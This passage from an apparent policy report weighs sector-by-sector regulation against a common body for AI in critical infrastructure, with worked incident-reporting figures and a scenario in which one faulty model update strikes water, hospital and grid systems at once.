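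Hayden's alternative looks easier to try first, because it needs no agreement on a new sector. But both approaches mainly protect AI companies from attacks and outages, which does not prevent a model from misreading a gauge.

### Sector regulators or a common body

The best argument for leaving AI to each sector's regulator is that an AI system's danger depends on how it is used. A 5% error in a forecast may cost an electricity trader some money, while the same error in a drug dose could kill a patient. Water inspectors know which readings matter and which explanations to doubt. The EU accepted part of this argument in 2026, when it moved AI in machinery out of the AI Act's main procedure and into machinery law to avoid overlapping rules.

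A common body has the advantage when one model serves many sectors. It can afford specialists that a small water regulator can't, and it can see when failures in different services have the same cause. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI depends on the power, water and telecommunications that it increasingly helps to run, so a failure in either can bring down the other. No single sector's regulator is responsible for both the AI and the services it depends on.

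Voluntary rules are quicker to write and change than binding ones. The three American agencies published their incident practices about three months after the attack on Hugging Face, while the AI Act's duties for utilities will start more than three years after the Act entered into force. Companies may also be more willing to describe a near-miss if they don't expect a fine. But the least careful companies can ignore voluntary rules, much as the driverless-car companies declined to answer Senator Markey's question about remote help.

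Pendleton and colleagues also argue for acting early, because AI could soon be so deeply built into infrastructure that fixing problems becomes prohibitively expensive. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. This argument supports early safeguards more clearly than it supports any particular law, because a badly written rule can also be expensive to reverse.

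Simple arithmetic shows how much each choice about incident reports matters. Suppose 400 operators, 100 in each of four sectors, use the same model, and a hidden fault affects each of them once in 20 years on average, making 20 cases a year in total. Suppose also that a regulator starts to suspect the model after three similar reports. The table shows the average wait for the third.

| | Each regulator sees only its own sector's reports | All regulators share their reports |
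|---|---|---|
| Operators report one case in five | 3 years | 9 months |
| Operators report every case | 7 months | 8 weeks |

In this example, sharing voluntary reports works almost as well as making reports compulsory without sharing them. Doing both works far better than doing either alone. The numbers depend on every report naming the model and its version, which existing reports often won't do. Aviation combines compulsory and voluntary reporting. US law requires airlines to report accidents, while pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't enforce aviation rules. Infrastructure regulators could likewise require reports of harm and protect voluntary reports of near-misses.

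### One faulty update in three sectors

Suppose a supplier updates its model on a Monday night. By Wednesday, a waterworks is adding slightly too little treatment chemical to muddy water, a hospital's software is missing some collapsed lungs, and a grid assistant is recommending the use of power lines that are already close to their limit. Each service is only a little worse than before, but the errors become dangerous on Friday, when a storm muddies the river, fills the emergency department and strains the grid at the same time.

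The arrangements and proposals would each leave a different part of this failure uncovered.

| Arrangement | Does it bind? | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 for utilities | Providers assess their systems one at a time, and nobody has to test them failing together |
| NIST profile | No | An operator can follow it fully without learning who else uses the model |
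| Montana's law | Yes, in one state | Each policy covers one operator's facilities |
| California's SB 833 | It would bind state agencies | A person who approves a dose can't see its effect on the hospital |
| RAND Europe's framework | No | It may reveal the shared supplier, but gives nobody the power to act |
| Financial supplier rules | Yes, in the EU and Britain | Water, hospitals and the grid fall outside them |
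| US incident practices | No | All three models stay within their tasks, so no control incident occurs |
| AI as a critical sector | Not by itself | It mainly addresses attacks and outages, and this update is neither |
| Outside audits | Only if a law requires them | An audit from before Monday describes the old version |

The AI Office comes closest to covering the whole chain, since it supervises the developer of the shared model. But someone first has to tell it that problems at a water utility in one country, a hospital in another and a power grid in a third began on the same night. A joint exercise would show whether anyone could make that connection. Regulators from several sectors would choose one version of a widely used model, announce a simulated fault, and time how long it takes to find every operator that runs it.
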